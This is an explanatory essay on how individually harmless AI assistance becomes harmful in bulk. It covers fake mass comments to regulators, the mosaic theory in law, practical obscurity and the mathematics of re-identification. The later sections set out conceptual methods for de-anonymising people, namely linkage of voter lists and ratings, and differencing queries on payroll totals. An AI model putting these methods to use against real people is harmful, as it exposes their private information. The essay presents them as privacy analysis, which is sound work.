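# How volume turns harmless AI assistance into harm

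## What does it mean for volume to make help harmful?

AI assistants do many small jobs that are harmless singly but can do harm in large numbers, such as looking up a public fact, fetching a web page or drafting a letter. For example, a resident might ask an assistant for help with a comment to the local air-quality regulator about a planned rule on gas heaters. A campaigner might ask for 10,000 comments on the same rule, each in different words and under a different name. Any one of the 10,000 could pass for the resident's, but together they give the regulator the false impression that thousands of people have commented.

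Aggregation harm is harm from a total whose parts each do little or no harm. An assistant that uses per-request judgement decides whether to help by looking at one request alone, so it misses aggregation harm because it never considers the total. It treats the 10,000th request for a harmless comment just as it treated the first. Making it stricter does not help much, since a rule strict enough to block the 10,000th comment would also block a resident who wants only one. The assistant can at least see the number when a campaigner asks for all 10,000 comments in one message, but not when the campaigner asks for each one in a new conversation.

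The two requests differ in the names used as well as the number of comments. One comment under an invented name is a small deceit that barely misleads anyone. Ten thousand comments under the campaigner's own name would deceive nobody and would mostly waste the staff's time. The campaigner needs both invented names and a large number of comments to fake a crowd.

A campaign in Southern California came close to this. In June 2025 the board of the region's air-quality district voted on rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item. The Los Angeles Times, in a story that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. The newspaper could not establish how the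 campaign had used AI. When the district's security team wrote to a small subset of the senders, five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them, but five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false. The board rejected the rules seven to five. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any such rules in court, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

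### Four ways in which quantity does damage

Separately harmless pieces of information can reveal something that needs protection once they are combined. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A researcher posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, masks the name, and mentions that this is a first paper. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. Anyone who combines the two posts with that list can work out the researcher's name.

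Courts, inboxes and web servers can handle only so much, and all their users share that limit, so overloading them does damage even when nothing is revealed and no one is deceived. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) gives the example of "vexatious litigants", who file large numbers of meritless claims. The law entitles them to file each claim, but together the claims overwhelm the court. The paper also collects 84 surges in demand for public services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. These attributions are not proof, and the method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. The imbalance of effort is clear, though. Writing a complaint with a chatbot takes seconds, while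 staff need far longer to read and answer it, according to Kommersant's summary of a *Guardian* report (2026). In that report, a senior Labour Party caseworker in Britain says that half of the emails the party receives involve AI in some way.

Large numbers of messages can also mislead readers about how many people wrote them. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that the health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all the bot responses addressed a single question, opposing restrictions on the sale of disposable vapes. Four in five of the valid respondents supported the restrictions. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered that question, support was about 80% without the bot responses and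 about 19% with them. Each bot response could have looked normal on its own, since the deception was about how many people had responded. The bots may not have used AI, as this kind of manipulation predates chatbots.

When AI removes the effort a task used to take, it causes harm less directly, by allowing abuse that used to be too much trouble. Schmitz and colleagues use a simple economic model in which people submit a request when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. If a bogus compensation claim takes two hours to write and brings in $10 on average, hardly anyone will bother. Once it takes one minute, the claim becomes worthwhile, although neither the claim nor the claimant's honesty has changed. The effort of investigating people protected their privacy in the same way, which lawyers call practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026)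 argues that the average person was never worth investigating, and its AI system matched professional investigators at 18 times lower cost.

But the same effort also deters honest people. Someone who cannot face a benefits form goes without the benefit, and some governments deliberately keep such burdens in place to reduce claims. Schmitz and colleagues therefore count easier access as a good in itself. Removing the effort does harm only to the extent that the effort was preventing abuse.

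### How the total grows

Sometimes harm is proportional to quantity. If each AI-written complaint takes a caseworker 20 minutes, three complaints take an hour and 3,000 take 1,000 hours. Judging each request separately works least badly in this case, because an assistant that counted 20 minutes against every complaint would reach the right total.

Harm can also arrive suddenly, past a threshold. A court that can decide 1,000 claims a month keeps up as long as it receives no more than that. At 1,100 it falls behind by 100 claims every month, and after a year 1,200 are waiting. Schmitz and colleagues observe that many public services run close to capacity, so a modest surge may be enough to overload them. The vaping consultation had a threshold too. If every valid respondent answered the question, supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly 16,750. Fake responses would have overturned that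 majority only once they exceeded that number, and the bots sent more than five times as many.

Harm that comes from combining facts can grow faster than proportionally. Suppose that someone collects n facts about one person, and that the damage comes from putting two facts together. Each fact can pair with the n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1). That figure counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of distinct pairs is

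n(n − 1)/2

Ten facts have 45 possible links between pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and a hundred have 4,950 (100 × 99 / 2), so ten times as many facts give 110 times as many possible links. Each new fact can be linked to every earlier one, so the eleventh adds ten possible links and the hundred-and-first adds a hundred. A late lookup can therefore do more damage than an early one, even though it looks no worse.

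The formula counts possible discoveries, but most pairs of facts reveal nothing. If one pair in a hundred reveals something, ten facts yield less than one discovery on average and a hundred yield about 50. Discoveries also repeat one another, so the harm should level off at some point. Once a snoop has the name, five more ways to find it add nothing. But some inferences need three facts, as the conference example did, and the number of triples grows faster than the number of pairs, from 120 among ten facts to 161,700 among a hundred.

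### Aggregation and contextual integrity

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove gave the combining problem its usual name, aggregation, in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, which he posted online in 2005 and published in 2006. He sorted privacy problems into four groups: the collection of information, its processing, its dissemination, and invasions of a person's life. Aggregation means gathering information about a person. It comes under processing, so it concerns what people do with data they already have. Open Rights Group's summary of the article, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, quotes his reason for treating aggregation as a separate problem: "The whole becomes greater than the parts."

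Solove's best-known example, from *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (2011), is a person who buys a book about cancer and a wig. The book alone suggests only an interest in the disease, and there could be any number of reasons for buying the wig. From the two purchases together, an observer can infer that the buyer has cancer and is having chemotherapy. The buyer might not mind people knowing, but would want to choose whether to tell them. The inference may also be wrong, since the wig could be for a play, and then the buyer has a different problem. Not all aggregation is harmful. A bookshop also aggregates information when it recommends titles based on past purchases.

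The legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo object that Solove's taxonomy has no clear boundary and can take in whatever information-based harm people are discussing. Solove (2026) replies in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that privacy problems resemble one another without sharing an essence, and that narrow definitions lead courts to overlook real injuries, especially when courts treat anything already exposed to the public as no longer private. This dispute matters little for aggregation, because the buyer of the wig has lost the choice of whom to tell, whatever the law calls the injury.

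Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. She developed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy struggled to do because nobody there is hiding anything. She distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern where the information may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not of their salary. A norm of distribution would let the doctor pass details of a patient's condition to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

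Chen and colleagues use a later form of the theory, which describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a university newsletter might tell its readers who won a scholarship, to celebrate the award. A stranger then copies the item into a profile of the student, next to an old address and a running club's timetable. The item is still public and true, but it has a new recipient and purpose, and on Nissenbaum's account that can be a violation.

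Aggregation needs several pieces of information, whereas a doctor can violate contextual integrity by telling a patient's employer one fact. Both ideas explain why "it was all public anyway" is not a complete defence of a compiled profile. Neither helps much with a swamped court or an invented crowd, because those harms have little to do with privacy.

### Agents and ordinary bulk work

Doing a task many times over now takes little effort or money, largely because of agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search, code and a browser. The user sets a goal, and the model picks an action, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task finished. When people did such work by hand, each further letter or lookup took minutes, and boredom also limited how much they did. With an agent, the instruction for 10,000 items is hardly longer than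 the instruction for ten. The computing often costs very little. The agent that Chen and colleagues built could profile a person for under $3. Agents also make it harder to judge requests one by one, because one instruction may turn into hundreds of searches, each of which looks like any other search. Flooding does not require full autonomy, though. In almost all of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand.

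Most bulk work is legitimate. A shop mails 10,000 customers about a product recall, and the customers know that one shop is writing to them. A manufacturer translates a catalogue of 10,000 parts, which burdens nobody. A researcher uses thousands of public court records to compare sentencing between counties, and publishes averages rather than profiles of named people. An assistant that resisted requests because they were large would mostly turn away users like these. AI developers call this over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request or giving deliberately limited help with it.

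Comments to a regulator are harder to judge. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the California campaign, said it made voicing concerns easy for constituents, and two of the five people who answered the district stood by their messages. If 10,000 residents each ask an assistant for help with a comment, the regulator will receive 10,000 fluent and rather similar letters, and it ought to count every one. An assistant that sees only one conversation may be unable to tell whether the user is a resident writing a single comment or a campaigner who has already produced thousands.

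## How do governments and courts treat harmless facts that reveal more together?

Governments faced aggregation harm long before AI assistants existed, because foreign spies can learn secrets by collecting public facts. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), as signed, lets federal officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

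To qualify as secret, information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official may not classify the information.

Suppose a defence laboratory keeps its research secret but publishes its project titles, since an outsider learns little from any one of them. One title mentions corrosion in deep seawater, another quiet pumps for small reactors, and a third the health of crews on long patrols. Someone who reads all three can guess that the laboratory is designing a nuclear submarine. If that plan is secret, the list meets both conditions, because the plan is a military matter whose disclosure would do damage that an official can describe, and no single title reveals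 it. An official could therefore classify the list even though each title stayed public.

### Quist's objection to secret lists of public facts

The US Defense Department did much the same with real project titles, because a full list showed the direction of its secret research. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought this was a mistake. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991), he points out that an adversary can make the same list from the same public titles, so classifying the official copy costs money without stopping the adversary. It also makes the classification system less credible, because staff see officials guarding information that anyone can look up.

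Quist's remedy is to classify the items that give the secret away. The laboratory could withhold the title about reactor pumps, and the remaining titles, about seawater and crews, would fit many projects. He bases this on the keystone principle, classification officers' rule that officials must not divide a secret so finely that every part is unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one piece must stay secret so that nobody can assemble the picture. So if a list of unclassified items reveals a secret, somebody made a mistake when classifying them.

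The Atomic Energy Commission had given similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. A single record shows a trivial quantity, but enough of them show total output, which may be secret. The commission advised classifying enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

Quist also offers a weaker argument that a list of unclassified items never deserves protection. If releasing one item at the lowest level of secrecy does 1 unit of damage and releasing an unclassified item does 0, then releasing a thousand unclassified items also does 0. But this assumes that damage adds up item by item, and in the submarine example the damage comes from reading the titles together. The keystone principle is more convincing because, on that view, the title about reactor pumps was never harmless to publish.

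The remedy works only before publication, since withholding a title achieves nothing once a rival has copied it. It also needs someone who controls all the pieces and can foresee what they would show together. A laboratory may be able to do both, but someone whose employer, street and running route appear on three different websites usually can't. Quist also limits his rule to compilations that add nothing of substance. An expert who picks the three revealing titles out of 3,000 has added judgement, and Quist does not apply the rule to that selection.

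Officials who classify the list instead have to decide how long it must be before it is classified. Some guides treated single inventory reports of secure communications equipment as unclassified, but a "substantially complete" listing as classified. In a later chapter, also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist asks whether that means 75% of the items, 95%, or 99%. He also asks whether a list of 23 missile silo locations, or of 499, should be classified if the location of one silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret. Any cut-off would treat two nearly identical lists differently.

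The Defense Department classified one of its indexes of report titles, although every title was unclassified. It refused a request for the index, and in a 1976 case a federal court ordered it to release all the unclassified entries. The department therefore released the whole index. The court never decided whether the department had been right to classify it.

### The mosaic theory in disputes over government records

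Judges faced the same problem when people demanded information that agencies wanted to withhold. *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) contains a much-quoted statement of the mosaic theory. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued because they believed the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The agency refused to confirm or deny this, and a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal. The judges compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of pieces that look harmless. Knowing whose messages the agency had collected could help a foreign government infer what the agency was looking for.

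The theory also spread to cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies and lets the agencies refuse only on listed grounds. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, its programme of research into controlling human behaviour. The Court accepted that an observer might use a seemingly harmless fact, such as a university's name, to work out which researcher there had helped the agency.

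*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) went further. Civil liberties groups asked for the names of people the government had detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government, accepting that a complete list could help terrorists map the investigation. Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that the majority had deferred to vague explanations. In *Sims* the Court could describe the inference it feared, that someone could identify a researcher from the name of a university, but here nobody outside the government could check what any particular detainee's name would add to what terrorists could learn.

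The legal scholar David Pozen criticised this use of the theory in his 2005 paper *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. An agency can claim that almost any record might reveal something sensitive to an adversary who combines it with other information, even if the agency only wants to avoid embarrassment. A judge who does not know what else the adversary has collected cannot disprove this and is likely to defer.

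Agencies often know more than judges. An intelligence officer may know which other pieces a rival already has, and explaining the danger in open court could give the rival the missing inference. This is a good reason to keep the explanation private, but the agency must still have one, and judges can read sensitive explanations behind closed doors. Pozen accepted that the theory was essentially valid and wanted courts to examine agencies' claims based on it more closely.

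### Practical obscurity

Courts have also protected people from compilations of public facts. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's record of arrests and convictions for Charles Medico, whose family's company had reportedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI assembles such records from police forces across the country, and much of what they contain is already public in some courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court still let the FBI refuse, because a national summary would provide all at once what people would otherwise have to search for place by place. The Court called this difficulty of finding scattered records "practical obscurity". The ruling also made it harder for the journalists to investigate possible corruption.

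Quist rejected the equivalent argument for state secrets, finding no justification for the exception some officials wanted, which would classify compilations that took "substantial effort" to put together. The two positions are compatible because they guard against different people, and a foreign intelligence service can pay clerks to search for months while a curious neighbour will rarely visit ten courthouses.

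In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. The links can stay if the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The case concerned two official notices, printed in a Spanish newspaper in 1998, about a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. The court reasoned that the results for a person's name give any user a more or less detailed profile of that person, built from facts that would otherwise be hard to connect.

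The newspaper did not have to delete its notices, and a search without the name could still find them. The remedy resembles Quist's because it removes one connecting piece and leaves the rest alone. Here that piece is the name, which most people would use to look someone up. Neither court had to say how many facts make a profile.

### How many days of tracking are too many?

American courts eventually began to consider the total amount of surveillance in cases about police tracking. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, since anyone could have seen the car on the road. But if following a car for an hour is never a search,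 a court that judges each hour separately will never object to a month of it. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey in the *Texas Law Review*, calls this older method sequential, because courts judged each government action separately. An AI assistant that judges each request separately likewise misses harm that arises only from many requests together.

*United States v. Maynard* (2010) departed from that method. Police had tracked Antoine Jones's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. The appeals court in Washington reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but nobody would see them all. The whole month also revealed things that no single journey could, such as what Jones did repeatedly and what he never did. As an example, the court imagined a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop that sells baby supplies.

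The Supreme Court reviewed the same 28 days in *United States v. Jones* (2012). A majority ruled against the police on the narrower ground that they had trespassed on the car by attaching the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, agreed that tracking someone for that long invades privacy even on public roads. One reason, the Court recalled in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), was that following a suspect for a long time used to be so difficult and costly that police rarely did it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the police had surely crossed the line before four weeks were up, but did not say when.

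*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned mobile phones rather than cars. Phone companies' records showed the approximate location of a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, about 101 times a day. One company supplied 127 days of records, and the police had ordered seven days' worth from another. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

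The American law professor Orin Kerr had warned against this approach in his 2012 paper *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He argued that courts should keep to the sequential method because they could not turn the mosaic theory into workable rules. An officer needs to know in advance how long surveillance may last. If the limit were ten days, it would be unclear whether the tenth day made the first nine unlawful too.

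Courts would also have to decide which surveillance to count together. Police might follow a suspect by GPS for a week, then by camera for a week, then through phone records for a third. A judge could treat that as three weeks of surveillance or as three separate weeks, and the suspect might win only if the judge combines them. Someone would also have to track the total across agencies. If a city force and a federal agency each watch the same person for six days, neither reaches a ten-day limit on its own, and neither may know about the other.

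These difficulties are serious, but they don't refute the idea that a month of tracking reveals more than one journey does. A Lawfare essay written as the Supreme Court took up *Carpenter* defended the theory as flawed but better than the alternatives. Under the sequential method, police could follow anyone for a year as long as each day's tracking was lawful, which is hard to accept.

Judges seem able to work with the idea that the amount of data matters. Dorf on Law's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) gives preliminary figures from about 550 cases. In 139 opinions, a court applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about what counts as a search. Seventy-one of those opinions accepted the idea, and none of the other 68 rejected it. Judges who accept it must still decide how much data makes a search, though, and Fairbanks's *Masterpiece or Mess* (2021) described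 lower courts as struggling with the Supreme Court's approach.

### Two hours of phone data

*Chatrie* tested how courts treat a small amount of location data. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its stored location data for phones within 150 metres of the building in the half hour before and after the robbery. Google supplied data on 19 unnamed users. Police narrowed these to nine, received two hours of location data for each, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

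The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little about someone's life for obtaining them to count as a search. An appeals panel had agreed earlier in the case. The panel called the data an "individual trip viewed in isolation" and contrasted it with the month of data in *Maynard*, in a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument in June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and a sixth agreed with the result for different reasons.

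Kagan's opinion gives several reasons not to draw a line by quantity. Two hours can be enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally. The Fourth Amendment has also never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far"; an officer who opens a front door just enough to see the rug has still searched the house. In the Court's landmark wiretap case, the police had obtained only 18 minutes of recordings.

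The government's proposal would also have raised the questions Kerr had asked. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer collect data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? Would a state investigation and a federal one get six hours each? In a brief to the Court, Kerr (2026) argued that Chatrie had probably lost his protection by choosing to turn on Google's location service, but urged the Court not to rely on the shortness of the period.

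The Court still considers aggregation, but in the whole database instead of the portion that police take. Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, and police could decide afterwards which two hours they wanted. Choosing two hours from a complete record with hindsight is very different from happening to follow someone for two hours. In July 2025 Google moved this data onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This protects people more than a limit on hours would, because there is no longer a central database to search.

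Chatrie could still lose. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and that court has since scheduled argument, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

### Licence-plate cameras

The rule in *Chatrie* suits information that is sensitive in any amount. It would be hard to apply to everything visible in public, because an officer who noticed one parked car would then be conducting a search. The Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, while the beeper in *Knotts* tracked a car on public roads. Licence-plate camera networks also cover public roads, but they can photograph the same car many times over weeks.

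Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 license plate cameras made by Flock. Residents sued, arguing that the network tracked them without a warrant. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), the trial court considered whether the practice had become so intrusive that it violated people's expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements. It noted that courts had almost uniformly held that photographing plates or querying a database of the photographs was not a search, although several federal judges had recently begun to depart from that view.

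The court ruled for the city in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, and the residents appealed. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting them, arguing that police combine the camera data with other data, which raises Kerr's question of what to count together. The Norfolk court's approach also still draws the legal line by quantity. If a network can become too intrusive as it grows, at some point one more camera makes it unlawful, and the city cannot tell in advance which one.

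Other courts disagree about how much data is enough. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes two rulings from autumn 2026. In Oklahoma, a deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate and received a month of Flock camera data, with more than 50 sightings across several states. Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence and called the cameras a form of "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found her reasoning unpersuasive. He described the camera data as a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road, and declined to speculate about what the network might become.

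Neither the number of location records nor the length of time they cover is a good guide to what the police could learn from them. The Oklahoma search involved fifty sightings in a month, or fewer than two a day. At one reading every two minutes, Google's service would record about 60 positions in the two hours at issue in *Chatrie*. The record counts are nearly equal, although a 30-day month is 360 times as long as two hours. The Oklahoma records give a rough outline of a month, while the *Chatrie* records give a detailed trace of an afternoon.

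A limit on quantity can also miss plain misuse, because a single photograph may be enough to identify a car near a demonstration. Norfolk officers gave "protestor identification" and the search for a stolen pet as reasons for querying the database, according to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), a digest of reporting by *The Virginian-Pilot*.

The law on Flock's license plate cameras remains unsettled. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) gives the challengers little chance of winning. In another appeal, civil liberties groups are asking the Sixth Circuit to require a warrant for license plate reader searches (Crocker, 2026, *We’re Asking an Appeals Court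 to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

### Naming what the combination reveals

The conditions in the executive order are useful well beyond state secrets. Anyone worried about a combination of facts can try to state the new thing it would reveal, then check whether any single fact already reveals it. Suppose someone asks a librarian which school a certain teacher works at, what hours her evening class runs and where the staff car park is. Together, the answers show where she will probably be alone after dark. If the person asks instead for her degrees, employer and published articles, the answers make up a CV, much of which she may have put online herself.

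After saying what the facts about the teacher would show, the librarian can consider how bad that would be, who is asking and whether that person could easily find out anyway. Naming the inference does not by itself decide whether to help. The journalists who wanted Medico's record could have named exactly what they hoped to learn, and they had a respectable reason for wanting it. The librarian will also sometimes fail to foresee an inference, and will then help with something harmful.

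Almost any fact could contribute to a harmful picture, so refusing whenever one might is not a workable way to avoid such mistakes. A bus timetable, a street map or a school's term dates could all help a stalker. A librarian who followed that standard would have to refuse almost every request, or else apply it occasionally and refuse people on a hunch. The government came close to this in the detainee case, where it withheld hundreds of names without having to show what any one of them would add.

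A few kinds of information are simpler to handle without counting how much has been disclosed. A live feed of one person's location can do harm within minutes, so limiting the hours of tracking would not protect that person. For most other facts the total matters, and someone has to be able to know it. A librarian who answers one question a week from each of five people cannot tell that they are working together.

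## How much do scattered facts reveal once they are joined?

A librarian can only guess how much five harmless answers about a teacher reveal together. How much combined facts reveal can be calculated mathematically in two situations: when someone has an anonymous record and wants to know whose it is, and when someone can ask many questions of a database of private records.

### Identification in bits

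Identifying one unknown person among the world's 8 billion or so takes about 33 bits of information. The best strategy is to ask yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of people remaining, and each halving supplies one bit. Two to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion, so 33 questions are enough.

Most facts don't split the crowd exactly in half. A primer by the digital-rights group EFF gives the general formula. If a fact is true of a share p of people, learning it supplies

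−log₂ p bits

A rarer fact supplies more bits because it rules out more people. A person's sex supplies about one bit. A birthday without the year, shared by one person in 365, supplies 8.5. A US ZIP code (postal area) with 20,000 residents supplies 18.6 bits, and one with 500 residents supplies 23.9.

The bits from separate facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. A star sign alone provides 3.6 bits, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the person's birthday. EFF calculates that "Capricorn" provides only 1.6 bits to someone who already knows the person was born in December. Adding up the bits from overlapping facts therefore overestimates what they reveal together.

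ZIP code, birth date and sex overlap very little, and together they identify most Americans. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, a mathematics blog post, takes a ZIP code with 9,330 residents. With 365 birthdays, 78 years of birth and two sexes, there are

365 × 78 × 2 = 56,940

possible combinations. If the residents are spread evenly over them, any one resident can expect to share all three facts with 9,329 / 56,940, or about 0.16, other people in the area. That is well below one, so most residents share their combination with nobody. Some still do, because chance puts two people in the same slot here and there. In ten runs of the simulation, between 84.3% and 85.7% of residents were unique.

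The even spread is a simplifying assumption that overstates how many people an attacker could identify. There are fewer 77-year-olds than 30-year-olds, and most Americans live in ZIP codes with more people than average. A companion post, *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts the average information in a ZIP code at 13.8 bits, which corresponds to an area of about 23,000 people in a country of 330 million. The expected number of others who share all three facts then rises to 0.4, and the proportion of people who are unique falls to about two-thirds.

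### Why two famous estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, which used 1990 census data to calculate that ZIP code, birth date and sex were likely to single out 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million). Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain why his 1990 figure was lower because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the 1990 data gave ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands.

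Her counting rule probably explains much of it. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the number of people in each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If there were no more people than combinations, she counted the whole group as identifiable. Otherwise, she counted nobody in it. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 6 × 2 = 4,380 combinations, so a ZIP code with 4,000 people of that age added 4,000 to her total. If their birthdays were evenly spread, only about 40% of them would be unique. The rule also misses unique people in larger groups, but overall it seems to overstate the total. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own lab, describes the 87% as a maximum.

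Golle's figure is the better estimate, although he too assumes that births fall evenly across the year. When he replaced the full date of birth with the month and year, only 4.2% of people were unique, and with the year alone, only 0.2% were. The day of the month adds just five bits of information, but in a ZIP code of 23,000 people it reduces the expected number of others who match from about 12 to less than one.

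### From unique to named

To put a name to a unique record, someone has to match it with another record that contains the same facts and a name. This is called linkage. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many states were collecting hospital records and passing them on to researchers and companies with the names removed, but often with the ZIP code, birth date and sex left in. Anyone who had both sets of records could match a diagnosis to a voter.

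Deleting birth dates would stop that match, but almost any detailed record of behaviour can take their place. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how little an attacker would need to know to find one subscriber in the data. Their program compared a handful of approximate ratings and dates with every record. It gave extra weight to obscure films, which carry more identifying information, and accepted the best match only if it scored far above the second best. Eight ratings singled out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were right to within three days.

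They then tried the method on a few dozen public profiles from the Internet Movie Database, where users rate films under names they choose. For two of the profiles, one Netflix record stood out clearly from all the others as a match. Two matches are too few to tell how often this would work, but they show what a match can reveal. The Netflix records contained films that the users had not rated in public, including some that hinted at their politics.

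Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues published a similar result about movement in 2013. They had 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country, which gave the hour of each call or text and the antenna that handled it. They picked a few points at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. The study measured how many records were unique, and an attacker who wanted a name would still have to know where a particular person had been on four occasions. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as identifying users with 95% accuracy.

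Sometimes a single sighting is enough to link a person to a record. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a release of New York taxi records with poorly disguised cab numbers. Press photographs of celebrities often showed the cab number, so anyone could look up the trip.

Being in a larger dataset protects people less than one might expect. Singling out one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information, or a little over five bits from each of four location points. Singling out one among 60 million, a population 40 times as large, takes only 5.3 more bits, or roughly one more point. In 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, with a cautious lower bound of 22%.

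Bits measure how close someone is to identifying a person, not how much harm a fact can do. Depression is common, so a diagnosis supplies few bits, yet exposing it can hurt a person far more than exposing a rare middle name. A user who wants a dossier, a compiled profile of one named person, already has the name. For that user, the bits help with linkage, which means working out whether the Maria Lopez on the running club's page is the Maria Lopez who teaches at the school.

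### Forbidden answers from permitted questions

An organisation that avoids linkage by releasing only totals can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a firm's payroll system gives total pay only for groups of ten or more employees. A user asks for the total pay of the sales department, which has 40 people, and gets $2,610,000. The user then asks for the total pay of sales staff hired before 1 March and gets $2,538,000 for 39 people. The difference, $72,000, is the pay of the one person hired since then.

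Both questions obey the rule, and raising the minimum group size to 30 would not help. The firm could check each new question against the same person's earlier ones, which would catch this pair unless a colleague asked the second question. But the number of combinations to check grows very fast, and a refusal can itself reveal information.

Rounding the totals to the nearest $100,000 would hide her salary from this attack. But Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that approximate answers can still reveal private information if there are enough of them. In their example, a database holds one secret about each person, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker knows everything else in the database and asks how many people in various groups have the disease. Even if every answer is wrong by up to 5% of the number of people in the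 database, the attacker can recover at least 80% of the secrets.

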